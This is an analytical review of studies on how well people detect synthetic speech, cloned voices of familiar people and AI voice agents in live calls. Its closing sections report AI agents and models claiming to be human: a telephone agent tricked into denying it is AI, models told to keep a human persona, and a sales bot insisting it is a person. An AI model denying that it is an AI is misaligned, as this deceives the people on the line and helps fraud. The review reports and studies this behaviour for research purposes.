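In the spliced clips, listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic parts and 11.4% of the human parts. Synthetic speech evidently stands out more next to human speech, much as Mai's listeners did better when they heard two versions of a sentence. But listeners also marked the human parts about three times as often as speech in the wholly human clips.

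Listeners also rated how each voice sounded, such as how mechanical or expressive it was. Fully synthetic clips scored more than a full point lower than human ones on a five-point scale, and spliced clips fell in between. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that people sense something wrong without identifying the voice as synthetic, and worry that a fraudster could persuade such a person to trust the voice anyway. They may be right, but the test format is another possible explanation. The instructions asked listeners to find the portions that sounded artificial, and the page had no button for marking the whole clip, so they could only judge the whole voice through the ratings. The synthetic clips also came from six systems of mixed quality, including YourTTS, which Malinka's listeners caught easily, so the lower ratings are not surprising.

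The written label vouching for a clip's source appeared on a random half of the trials and had no detectable effect on how much synthetic speech listeners marked. They marked about 3 percentage points more of it without the label, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. That result is compatible with no effect, but also with the label reducing detection by up to 7 points, a large drop for listeners who marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall. The label did seem to save them effort, since they spent 32 seconds less on labelled clips. These listeners knew they were looking for fakes, and a reassuring label may have more effect on people who don't suspect one.

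### Scam scripts

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested something closer to a fraudulent call. They wrote four short openings for scams involving a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a game-show prize, and had a human and a generic synthetic voice read each one, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners classified an average of 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. The researchers conclude that people reliably do worse than guessing, yet have moderate to high confidence in their answers.

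The accuracy figure seems inconsistent with the d′ of about 0 in the same paper. An unbiased listener with 37.5% accuracy on each kind of clip would call 37.5% of the human voices and 62.5% of the synthetic voices human, which gives a d′ of −0.64. A negative d′ that size would mean listeners could hear a difference but consistently labelled the voices the wrong way round.

The explanation is that listeners had a third option, "Uncertain", which the researchers scored as wrong, so guessing doesn't produce 50% accuracy. If a quarter of the answers had been "Uncertain" and the rest coin flips, accuracy would be 37.5% with a d′ of 0. The clip-by-clip results imply that between 41 and 70 of the 352 answers were "Uncertain", which is less than a quarter. That leaves 42% to 47% of the definite answers right, and a d′ between −0.35 and −0.1. Listeners therefore did a little worse than guessing, but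 by much less than the headline accuracy suggests. The reported significance test against 50% doesn't apply.

Even the small shortfall comes from very few voices. One synthetic voice, "Michael", and one human speaker shared the bank and prize scripts. The most common answer was wrong on seven of their eight clips and tied on the other. Another synthetic voice and another human shared the tax and lottery scripts, where the most common answer was right four times and wrong four times, as guessing would produce. The study had only four voices, and happened to include a synthetic voice that sounded human and a human who sounded synthetic. It shows that such voices exist, but not that people in general get the answer backwards.

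Bhatti and colleagues' evidence on confidence is cruder than Erscoi and Kinnunen's, but more useful in one respect, because they list the most common confidence rating for each clip. They describe how they would compute a confidence-accuracy gap but report no figure, and readers can't calculate one because the scale was verbal, from "very confident" to "not confident at all". On the 11 clips where the most common answer was wrong, the most common rating was "very confident" five times. On the four where the most common answer was right, "very confident" was the most common rating only once, in a tie. So few clips prove little, but the pattern looks like Listener Q's. Twelve of the 22 listeners said that their confidence fell as the test went on, so some of them may have begun to realize that they were making mistakes.

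Experts may do better in this respect, since the two Czech examiners in Malinka's test weren't confident in their mistakes.

### The cues people cite

Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, collected far more evidence on how people decide. Each of their 1,212 participants classified 20 clips from one of three standard research collections as real or synthetic, and wrote down anything that had affected each decision. Overall accuracy was 73%. Coders sorted about 21,000 usable written answers into eight groups.

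| Reason given | Typical remarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody | Tone, cadence, emotion | 22% |
| Speaking style | Accent, articulation, choice of words | 18% |
| Robotic | "Mechanical", "glitchy", no detail | 18% |
| Human-like | "Natural", "real", no detail | 17% |
| Recording quality | Background noise, microphone, distortion | 14% |
| Liveliness | Breathing, mouth sounds | 5% |
| Disfluency | Pauses, filler words | 4% |
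| Speed | Rushed or slow speech | 2% |

More than a third of these answers, those in the robotic and human-like groups, only restate the listener's verdict. This complicates the paper's account of which cues mislead. Warren and colleagues report that people were wrong more often than right when they described a human clip as robotic, and when they described a synthetic clip as human-like or mentioned its breathing. But someone who calls a voice robotic has almost always just answered "computer", which is the wrong answer for a human clip. A fairer test would measure how often people who cited breathing were right across both kinds of clip.

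Participants' comments illustrate the problem with cues. Many believed that computers couldn't produce accents, so they took any accented voice for a person. One heard an Irish accent, called the clip human, and then began to wonder whether that belief was wrong. Another wrongly concluded that a voice was human after hearing breathing, and a third judged a clip human because of laughter in the background. Participants also blamed flaws on a bad microphone or a filter, or decided that a flat delivery was just how newsreaders talk. On any phone call, listeners can similarly blame flaws on the line.

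A cue only helps if it turns up more often in one kind of speech than in the other. Some cues did in Warren's collections, which date from 2021, and people did best on both kinds of clip when they cited odd speed, misplaced pauses or poor recording quality. In Barrington's test, "um" and mouth clicks were common in the recordings that every listener recognised as human. In Bhatti's test, "uh" and "um" didn't help listeners tell the voices apart, because the researchers had written the same ones into the scripts for both the human and the synthetic voices. Listeners still relied on them. Of 315 coded remarks, 112 concerned interruptions such as pauses, fillers, stutters and breathing, which people generally took as signs of a human.

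Emotion was a misleading cue, because listeners took expressive synthetic voices for people and human speakers with a flat delivery for machines. A few listeners distrusted any voice that sounded "too smooth" or "too flawless". One relied mostly on context, reasoning that a bank would obviously use an automated voice.

Anyone who generates a voice can add breaths, hesitations and a noisy room, and people who take these as signs of a human speaker will be confidently wrong. This probably explains much of the poor resolution in listeners' confidence. A few years ago a breath was real evidence of a human speaker, so a listener who hears one feels sure.

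The cues listeners can use also depend on their hearing. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed 30 video clips each to 80 people, 49 of them deaf or hard of hearing. When only the soundtrack was fake, hearing participants caught 90.3% of the clips and hard-of-hearing participants 90.0%. People with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly and distort pitch, caught 79.4%. Deaf participants without implants caught 41.2%, no more than the share of genuine clips they rejected. Overall, the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also rejected 29.7% of genuine clips, against 11.2% for hearing people, so some of the implant users' successes may reflect a general wariness.

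### Training

Most attempts to train people to detect synthetic voices have improved accuracy by a few percentage points at best. Practice alone helps little. In Warren's test, listeners got no feedback, and their accuracy stayed level over the 20 clips. Hearing examples beforehand gave Mai and colleagues' listeners only a small gain. Players in Müller and Choong's game stopped improving after about 20 rounds, even though they were given the right answer after each one.

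Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a short training session in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. Thirty native Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A third of the sentences came from three human speakers, and the rest from clones of those speakers made with the open-source system GPT-SoVITS. Half the clones came from a model given extra training on a story the speaker had recorded ("fine-tuned"), and half from a model without it. The participants then listened for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and afterwards judged recordings of 297 sentences they hadn't heard before.

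| Speech to detect | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy that an unbiased listener would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, against both kinds of clone | 0.383 | 0.536 | 58%, then 61% |
| Clones without fine-tuning, against human | 0.512 | 0.764 | 60%, then 65% |
| Fine-tuned clones, against human | 0.266 | 0.341 | 55%, then 57% |

Every value rose, but the overall change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), as did the largest single increase after correction for multiple tests. The study had only 30 participants, so these results don't establish that there was no improvement. A gain of two to five points, larger for the cruder clones, fits the data better. It is also unclear whether the labels caused the gain, because the study had no comparison group that heard the same stories unlabelled.

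The training had a much clearer effect on response bias. Participants leaned towards answering "human" before it and "AI" afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that participants may have worked out that two-thirds of the recordings were synthetic. If so, leaning towards "AI" made sense for those who could barely tell the voices apart, since answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%. The same bias would make listeners less accurate on the telephone, where most callers are human.

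Yang's team estimated how listeners' brain activity followed changes in the loudness of speech over the next half-second. Before training, they found no reliable difference between human speech and the two kinds of clone. Afterwards, they found differences at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. They conclude that the auditory system learns to register the distinction before people can use it in their judgements. However, they tested the two sessions separately, and finding a difference in only one doesn't show that the sessions differ. When they analysed the strength of brain rhythms over whole sentences in the same recordings, they found no difference between the kinds of speech in either session.

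Feedback on specific fakes doesn't help people much more. Hashmi's participants improved by 4.7 points on FakeAVCeleb and 8.6 on DFDC, almost entirely by missing fewer fakes. The second round repeated videos whose answers they had already seen, so they could have scored 100% from memory, but they got about 68%. They also changed their answers on roughly three videos in ten, sometimes from right to wrong.

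Teaching listeners specific cues has had mixed results. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024), researchers taught undergraduates to listen for features that sociolinguists had chosen, and compared their answers before and after training with those of a control group. Sun and colleagues list pitch, pauses, audible breath and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t" among the cues used in this line of work, and describe modest gains, with fewer "unsure" answers. Fewer "unsure" answers may not be an improvement if the students were right to be unsure. In the test before training, 16 of the 20 clips were fake, so a student who only became more willing to answer "fake" would have seemed to be a better listener.

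General warnings help even less. Köbis's team had some participants read about the dangers of deepfakes and offered others money for correct answers, but neither group did better than the rest. In Bhatti's study, listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 40% of the clips right, about the same as everyone else.

Warren and colleagues also give the example of a bank that might train its call-centre staff to treat any flaw in the audio as a sign of a synthetic voice. Staff would miss fewer fakes but turn away more genuine customers. In signal detection terms, the training would change their response bias but not d′.

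The clearest recent success is with faces. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, report that teaching people to look for particular visual flaws has mostly failed, so they built their training on people's overall impressions of a face. The University of Victoria's announcement, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* (MacLaurin, 2026), describes the method as quick, effective and robust. A version for voices is worth trying, because Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners formed lower overall impressions of synthetic speech even where they marked little of it. But Ivory's team found that people's skill with faces predicted almost nothing about their skill with voices, and the makers of synthetic voices also work to improve the overall impression those voices give.

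## Cloned voices of people the listener knows

Most listeners in these tests judged strangers' voices, but fraudsters tend to copy someone their victim knows, such as a boss or a grandchild. The victim can compare the voice with their memory of the real one, which should make a poor copy easier to catch. But the victim also has reasons to believe the caller and to want to help, which may lead them to accept even a poor copy.

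### Who is speaking, and is it a person at all?

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, point out that a clone may sound as natural as a real recording and still not sound like the person it copies. A clone may also have the right voice but an odd rhythm, which a relative might blame on the phone line.

In Barrington and colleagues' identity test, 304 people judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without being told that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for every pair of real recordings of one speaker, and for 83% of pairs in which one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker. For pairs of different real speakers whom software had matched for similarity, the median was 11%, so listeners weren't just answering "same person" every time.

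Tang and Groh ran a much larger test, with nearly 125,000 judgements by 1,290 listeners. They used the voices of 100 American public figures and clones made with a commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. Their listeners were less likely than Barrington's to match clips of the same speaker, and more likely to match clips of different speakers.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all answers) |
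|---|---|---|
| One speaker, both clips real | 100% | 69% |
| Real clip and that speaker's clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two different real speakers | 11% | 26% |
| Real clip and another speaker's clone | 4% | 27% |

Differences in recording conditions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies for genuine clips of one speaker. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips through the same web page, presumably each using one microphone, while Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts. When Tang and Groh played two parts of a single recording, "same person" answers rose from 69% to 91%. Listeners seem to compare the sound of the room and microphone as well as the voice.

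These rates also show that recognising a voice is decent evidence against a human impostor but hardly any against a clone. In Tang and Groh's test, listeners were 2.7 times as likely to answer "same person" when both clips came from the same real speaker as when the second came from a different real speaker, but only 1.2 times as likely as when the second was a clone of the first speaker. Barrington's medians give ratios of 9 and 1.2.

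In Barrington's real-or-AI test, people judged longer clips more accurately, but in the identity test longer clips made them more likely to answer "same person", whether or not one of the voices was a clone. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because unscripted speech was easier to judge. Such questions may help people notice that a voice is synthetic, but a longer conversation might also make them surer of who is calling.

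### Does knowing the voice help?

Both tests mostly measured how well people compare clips of unfamiliar voices. Tang and Groh used celebrities, but in 78% of trials the listener did not pick the right name from a list of four. Recognising someone you know instead draws on long-term memory, and Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that matching unfamiliar voices is considerably less accurate. Lavan and colleagues therefore expect that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to the speaker's partner or close friends.

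People often mistake two recordings of one stranger for two different people, but they make this mistake less often with speakers they know. Someone who has heard their sister hoarse, half asleep and furious has learned how much her voice can vary. This helps them recognize her, but it might also make them more likely to accept a clone of her voice.

In *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021), 200 participants heard pairs of clips and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the same person was speaking. When a real speaker was paired with their clone, participants answered "no" 50% of the time for unfamiliar voices and 80% of the time for two famous voices, Donald Trump's and Michelle Obama's. Later researchers have described these as rates of telling artificial voices from real ones, but the participants were judging identity. They may have thought a famous person's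 clone sounded human but like somebody else.

The result suggests that knowing a voice helps people notice a bad copy of it. But participants were also more cautious about genuine pairs of famous voices, accepting 76% of them, compared with 91% of genuine pairs from unfamiliar speakers. The test included only two famous speakers, and the software may just have copied those two badly. The software was also crude by today's standards.

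The other figure is 37%, which Gohsen and colleagues give in their review for how often people recognised the clone of a professor they knew. In the original experiment, reported in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow, Binder and colleagues trained a model on three hours of a German professor's speech and played 11 cloned and 10 genuine clips to 102 people. But about a third of these people did not know the professor's voice.

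Each group's percentage matches the number of clips that most of the group judged correctly, so "55%" means 6 clones out of 11. The 37% is the average of these percentages, weighted by group size, so it isn't a share of individual answers either. The counts are more informative than the percentages.

| Listeners | Number | Clones the majority caught (of 11) | Genuine clips the majority accepted (of 10) |
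|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him from online lectures | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Colleagues and faculty members | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Others, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 3 | 4 |

(The labels on the paper's own table of these counts seem to be swapped, since its rows, not its columns, add up to 11 clones and 10 genuine clips.)

Students who had met the professor did best on both genuine and cloned clips, and the mostly unfamiliar group did worst. Familiarity may not explain the students' advantage, because the professor's colleagues, who presumably also knew the voice, caught no more clones than the mostly unfamiliar group. Barnekow and colleagues suggest that the students were more motivated, had better hearing and, because they worked in IT, had a better feel for the subject. Any of these could explain the gap without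 familiarity. The unfamiliar group may have done poorly on genuine clips because the team had added noise and reverberation to the professor's real recordings to mask their studio quality. People who had never heard the professor may have taken the distortion for a sign of a synthetic voice.

Tests with newer clones are less encouraging. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played 28 Spanish speakers interview clips of Spanish celebrities and ElevenLabs clones of their voices. These listeners seem to be the Spanish half of San Segundo's test. They judged whether each clip was natural or artificial and said whether they knew the voice. They were right 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, each person heard only 20 such clips, so the margin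 of error on that difference is at least 7 points either way. The result is consistent with familiarity improving accuracy by as much as 10 points or reducing it by 4.

In one experiment, familiarity with a speaker seemed to make cloned voices harder to detect. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, describes preliminary results from 120 participants in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Participants identified 63% of the AI-generated samples of Donald Trump's voice, but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian's, a YouTube presenter with a smaller following. McVean's explanation is that a famous voice reminds listeners of everything they think about the person. One participant, for example, called the speaker an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump.

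That plausibly explains one answer, but comparing two speakers can't show much about the effect of fame. Software may copy some voices better than others, and far more recordings of Trump are available to copy. McVean also gives no figure for genuine clips, so people may simply have tended to answer "real" for Trump. His voice was one of the two that Wenger's participants rejected so readily. The two teams asked different questions about clones from different systems, and neither used enough famous voices to separate the effect of fame from that of copy quality.

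For celebrities and lecturers, familiarity seems to help a little or not at all. None of these experiments tested whether people can detect a clone of their own mother or husband, which is the case that matters most for family scams. McVean plans to study relatives and friends next. The University of York's *Michael Caine lends voice to York deepfake research* (2026) describes a project, announced in August 2026, that compares genuine recordings of the actor with a licensed replica.

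### How a friend's clone sounds

The closest study to such a test measured impressions rather than detection. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated the real and cloned versions of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people who knew none of the speakers rated the same voices.

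Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings, while people who knew the speakers rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent, or at best about the same. The closer people who knew the speaker thought a clone came to the original, the higher they rated it. Rosi and colleagues suggest that the software smooths out accents and speaking styles towards an average that people like. Strangers may therefore find the voice pleasant, while people who know the speaker notice that some of the speaker's own character is missing.

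Friends therefore do notice the difference, at least when they have time to rate a voice and know that the experiment involves clones. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who heard a virtual character speak with a familiar person's cloned voice often recognised it, but they too stressed how it differed from the original. Listeners who hear a difference may still not decide that a caller is a fraud, since a friend who sounds a little flat could be tired.

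### Noticing something and saying so

Wenger's team also tested people who had no reason to listen for fakes. Fourteen computer science students joined what they thought was an interview about speech recognition, with two researchers from their own department and all cameras off. One of the researchers spoke only through a clone of their own voice, made with the same crude system that the survey participants had often rejected. All 14 students answered this interviewer's questions, opened a web page on request and gave their student ID numbers, and none voiced any doubt. Half of them were at least somewhat familiar with that interviewer's voice, and they behaved no differently from the rest.

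The researchers gave four students no excuse for the quality of the voice, and when they revealed the trick, all four said that the voice had seemed off. The other ten had heard beforehand that the interviewer was unwell, and seven of them said that this had settled any concern. Comments quoted in the paper suggest that two of the ten also had some doubts. The sample is small, but if the excuse had made no difference, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that all four students without it would be among the six who had doubts.

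Some of the students who doubted the voice kept quiet because they thought it would be rude to comment on someone's voice, and others because they trusted an invitation that had come through the department. One thought the voice was obviously fake but said nothing, having taken part in deception studies before. Listening tests require every participant to give a verdict, but in conversation people who suspect something can go along with it, as these students did.

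*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study listed by the German security research centre CISPA, came closest to reproducing a family scam. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person agreed to have their voice cloned, and the other received a simulated scam call in that voice, apparently from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive in getting people to comply. Both members of the pairs thought such a call would work best in a supposed family emergency. The only immediate defence they saw was a hard-to-guess code word agreed in advance, which doesn't depend on anyone hearing that the voice is fake.

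The researchers analysed what the participants said about the experience and did not set out to estimate a success rate. Seven calls would be too few for a useful estimate. Even if all seven people had complied, the true rate in the wider population could be as low as 65%, by the usual statistical standard. By the same standard, Wenger's 14 silent students are compatible with nearly one person in five speaking up. Every call combined the cloned voice with a trusted phone number, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A relative's number on the screen might persuade people even if the voice were only roughly right. To find out, researchers would need to vary the two separately, and probably to recruit hundreds of families.

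### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known clone of a familiar voice outside the laboratory imitated President Biden in a 40-second recorded message, used in phone calls in New Hampshire in January 2024. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the message, and Lingo Telecom, a telecommunications company, transmitted the calls. Both were later fined. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the need for AI rules, the Associated Press reported in 2024.

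Nearly everyone who answered the phone would have known the voice, though from television rather than conversation. They couldn't ask it questions, but that would not have seemed strange because recorded messages from politicians are common before American elections.

Investigators could estimate how many people received the call, but not how many believed it. Some recipients would have hung up within seconds or learned the call was fake before voting day, and some who stayed home may never have planned to vote. The case shows that someone with little money could reach a great many voters with a president's cloned voice, but it can't be used to estimate how well the clone worked.

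The same is true of other imitations of public figures. Gohsen and colleagues report that in 2023, cloned voices of newsreaders on the German programme *Tagesschau* spread false stories about the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2025, far-right social media channels copied the voice of the journalist Georgina Findlay. View counts for such clips would include people who shared them as jokes or warnings.

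### What fraud complaints can and cannot show

Fraud statistics have the opposite gap, because complaints come mainly from people whom a scam has harmed. People who recognised the scam and hung up have little reason to file one. In the United States, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, collect complaints from the public and publish totals, which are useful for tracking money that people know they have lost and for spotting new schemes.

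The number of complaints about cloned voices depends on how many such calls fraudsters make, what share of them succeed and what share of victims report the loss. If a tenth of victims report it, 100,000 cloned calls with a 1% success rate lead to 100 complaints, and so do 10,000 calls with a 10% success rate. A rise in complaints from one year to the next could therefore mean that there were more calls, that the clones were better or that victims had become more willing to report, perhaps because the news had made them aware of such scams.

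Complaints also depend on the victim's belief that the voice was synthetic, which is hard for victims to judge. A caller who sobs and says little can pass for a grandchild without any software. A victim who has read about voice cloning may well conclude, after learning that the grandchild was safe at home, that the voice was cloned, and nobody can check this without a recording of the call.

If cloned calls are rare, such mistakes could outnumber the true cases. For example, 50 of 1,000 complaints about callers impersonating a relative might involve a clone. If the victims did about as well as Barrington's listeners, who recognised 61% of clones and mistook 33% of human voices for synthetic ones, about 30 of the 50 would correctly report a synthetic voice, and about 310 of the other 950 would wrongly report one. The official count would be about 340, nearly seven times the true number.

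Real victims, unlike participants in a listening test, have learned that the caller was lying, so their error rates may be quite different. They could also undercount clones, if most people who have heard a good clone assume that a human impersonator fooled them. A better estimate would come from analysing recordings where they exist and asking a random sample of households about every suspicious call in the past month, including those they cut short, so that people who hung up are counted.

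## Live conversations with AI voice agents

Someone listening to a recording can only judge the sound, but someone on a call can also interrupt, make an odd request, ask whether the caller is a machine, or notice how long the caller takes to reply. People have so far identified voice agents fairly easily in conversation, but the newest agents lack some of the faults that made older ones easy to recognize. Asking is unreliable because the answer depends heavily on what the agent's operator has told it to say.

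### Delay and interruption

Until recently, most voice agents worked as a chain of programs. One detected that the caller had stopped speaking and transcribed the words, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech system read it aloud. Each step added delay. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) reports an average delay of 3.79 seconds for agents on video calls, against about 250 milliseconds between people talking face to face in English. Telephone agents may be faster. *Voice quality benchmark*, by Cekura, a company that tests such agents, covers 270 calls to nine commercial products. The fastest had a median reply time of 2.38 seconds, nearly ten times the human gap.

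A chain also struggles with interruptions, because the agent has to notice that the caller has cut in and then stop talking. Newer "full-duplex" models avoid this by processing incoming and outgoing speech at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model, to developers on 10 September 2026 (Brückner 2026, *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*). In October the payments company Block showed another, Dessa, which laughs in mid-sentence and murmurs along while the other person talks. According to Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Block trained Dessa only on recorded human conversation, so its speech includes sighs and stumbles. Block has released only hand-picked demonstrations, so it is too early to say how often Dessa would fool people.

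### Telling agents from people in conversation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of conversational speech, in *Human or Machine?* Volunteers recorded conversations with nine speech systems, usually after asking the system to play a role, such as a friend back from holiday, and not to mention what it was. In an online game, 397 people then heard these conversations, mixed with conversations between two people and with scripts that text-to-speech software read aloud. They made 2,968 judgements of whether the second speaker was human.

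| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 87% | 70% |
| Most convincing speech system | 31% (Kimi) | 23% (GPT-4o) |
| Least convincing speech system | 7% (Qwen3) | 10% (ChatGLM) |
| Text-to-speech reading a script (Spark-TTS) | 26% | 37% |

The English percentages are less reliable than they look because they seem to rest on very few judgements. Across both languages, judges recognised 70.3% of the conversations between people, almost exactly the Chinese rate, so only a few per cent of those judgements can have been about English conversations. The English percentages also match very small counts, such as 13 out of 15 for the human speakers and 4 out of 13 for Kimi.

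Pooled over both languages, the judges' d′ was about 1.5 for the speech systems and 0.9 for the scripted conversations read aloud by software, close to the 0.92 for recordings in Müller and Choong's game. The judges detected the speech systems more easily, which suggests that the way these systems conversed revealed them as AI as much as their sound did.

Ratings of the conversations on 18 features are consistent with this. The systems came close to people on logic, memory and pronunciation, but did worse on rhythm. They stressed the wrong words and left out fillers and breaths. They also agreed, apologised and thanked people too much, and used formal sentences that sounded written. The judges most familiar with AI were 78.8% accurate, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

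However, the judges only overheard the conversations and couldn't ask questions. Li and colleagues also evened out the pauses, dropped many human conversations that contained interruptions, and removed any in which the system admitted it was a machine. These choices made the machines harder to detect, so people on real calls with the same systems would probably have done better. But those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and full-duplex models trained on human conversation are meant to supply much of what the ratings showed was missing.

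Barrington and colleagues recorded video calls in which 200 paid participants talked directly with an AI agent. The participants did not know beforehand that their partner would be an AI, and the researchers instructed the agents to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants reported realising within ten seconds that their partner was an AI, another 13% within half a minute, and only 1% reported never realising.

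These figures probably overstate how well participants could detect an AI. None of them had a human partner, so the study can't show how many would have mistaken a real person for an AI. They were also asked how long they took to notice, which revealed that their partner was an AI. They relied heavily on faces too. Unnatural movement accounted for 18% of the cues they named and facial expression for 11.3%, while voice accounted for 16.1%. Only 6.6% of the cues concerned timing, despite the long delays, so a slow reply may be a weaker sign of AI than the length of the delay suggests. It is probably weaker still on the telephone, where people often wait while someone looks up a booking.

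Nobody seems to have published a study in which people talk by phone with either a person or an AI agent and then judge which it was. Researchers have run this experiment with written chat. In a UC San Diego study, judges took GPT-4.5, playing a human persona, for the person 73% of the time. People evidently can no longer reliably identify a machine from its words alone, at least when someone has written its persona with care.

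SquadStack, which sells voice agents for sales calls in India, advertises that 81% of finance leaders couldn't tell its agent from a human caller in blind tests. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part and how they judged the human callers.

### Asking the caller

People on a call can ask whether they are talking to an AI, but many don't. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave 784 people in 49 countries the last line of a conversation with a possible AI, and asked what they would say next to find out whether it was one. Of the 3,152 replies, 31% asked directly. A further 18% asked about the other party's life or background, such as whether they were married, and 11% asked for something an AI might not be able to do, such as a video call. More than a third made no explicit attempt to find out, although some of these people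 checked the organisation's story or ended the conversation.

Direct questions were least common in the scam and dating scenarios. The researchers suggest that people in the dating scenarios didn't want to offend a real match. Some of Wenger's students kept quiet about an odd voice for a similar reason.

Giving a caller a task can work better than asking whether it is an AI. 快科技's *AI装真人客服电话推销 机主两个问题直接戳破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an investment sales call in which the caller insisted it was a real person. The person who answered asked it to recite a classical essay and multiply 432.5 by 5,467. It did both fluently, giving the correct answer of 2,364,477.5, and went on trying to sell. This exposed it as an AI because very few human salespeople could have done both. An operator could make this test less effective by telling the agent to laugh off such requests.

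### Fraudsters, companies and models

Deception about who or what is calling can come from a person using a synthetic voice to cheat someone, a company that has its agent pass as human, or a model that denies being an AI without being told to. These need different remedies, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

People have used synthetic voices to deceive others in many documented cases, including the Biden robocall, but there is no good estimate of how often this happens or works. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of over $893 million, according to Stone (2026), in *AI Voices Now Talk Like People. How to Beat the Scam Calls*, but that total covers all uses of AI, including those without a voice. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, which connects a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line. In controlled tests, it obtained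 sensitive information from people at "substantial rates", but the tests did not measure whether people noticed that the voice was synthetic.

The best-known case of a company's agent passing as human is Google's Duplex. In May 2018 Google played recordings of the system booking a hair appointment and calling a restaurant, which Google Research's *Google Duplex* describes as conversations with real businesses. *Google Duplex* also calls transparency "a key part" of the service but doesn't say how the company would achieve it. Critics objected immediately because the system sounded like a person and the people answering didn't know otherwise. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, complained that the company had recognised the problem only belatedly. BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone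 Calls* reported that Google then promised to ship Duplex "with disclosure built in" but didn't explain how that would work.

Early coverage made Google seem to have broken the promise when the first customers got the feature in November 2018, but it isn't good evidence that Google did. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* quotes an early version of a story in The Verge, in which a caller told a restaurant only that "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded". The Verge (2018) later updated the story with Google's position that its AI always identifies itself, and that "from Google" is enough when a human employee makes the call. The update implies that the caller was a person. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that Meta tested the opposite arrangement, in which people in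 a call centre made calls on behalf of its "AI agent".

Bland AI, a San Francisco company that sells telephone agents, provides a clearer case. In a widely shared 2024 video, a man called the number on a billboard reading "Still hiring humans?" and Bland's agent admitted to being an AI. But when WIRED's reporters then tested the agent, it was "easily tricked" into saying it was human, according to WIRED's *The Blurred Reality of Human-Washing*. GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* describes one test in which the agent took medical notes for a doctor's office. Bland's head of growth replied that the company serves businesses in controlled settings and audits its system for unethical uses, VentureBeat reported. Even if so, that doesn't guarantee that the agent will tell the truth about itself.

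Some agents disclose that they are AI. 김 (2026), in *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유*, describes a Korean recruiter's account of a call from a job applicant's AI assistant, which immediately said what it was. The recruiter thought less of the applicant for not making the call themselves. Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose, since undisclosed sales bots can sell as well as skilled human callers. Occasionally, a harmless product is designed to deceive the person on the line. Lavan and colleagues mention Daisy, an agent that the phone company O2 built to waste scammers' time.

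It is unknown how many companies tell their agents to pass as human, but audits leave little doubt that the instruction works. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models in writing whether they were AI, using 20 versions of the question. When told not to say they were AI, all six admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the same instructions raised the rate, but not above 25%. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, three leading models told to keep up a human persona never admitted to being an AI when questioned in writing, in 100 attempts each, although truthful disclosure is supposed to be a central safeguard in commercial models.

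For *RealityTest*, the researchers took the three most forthcoming text models and the three most forthcoming speech models, and varied only the instructions.

| What the setup contained | Share of direct questions that got a clear admission |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% to 91% |
| A role, such as bank adviser | 52% to 78% |
| A role, and "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |

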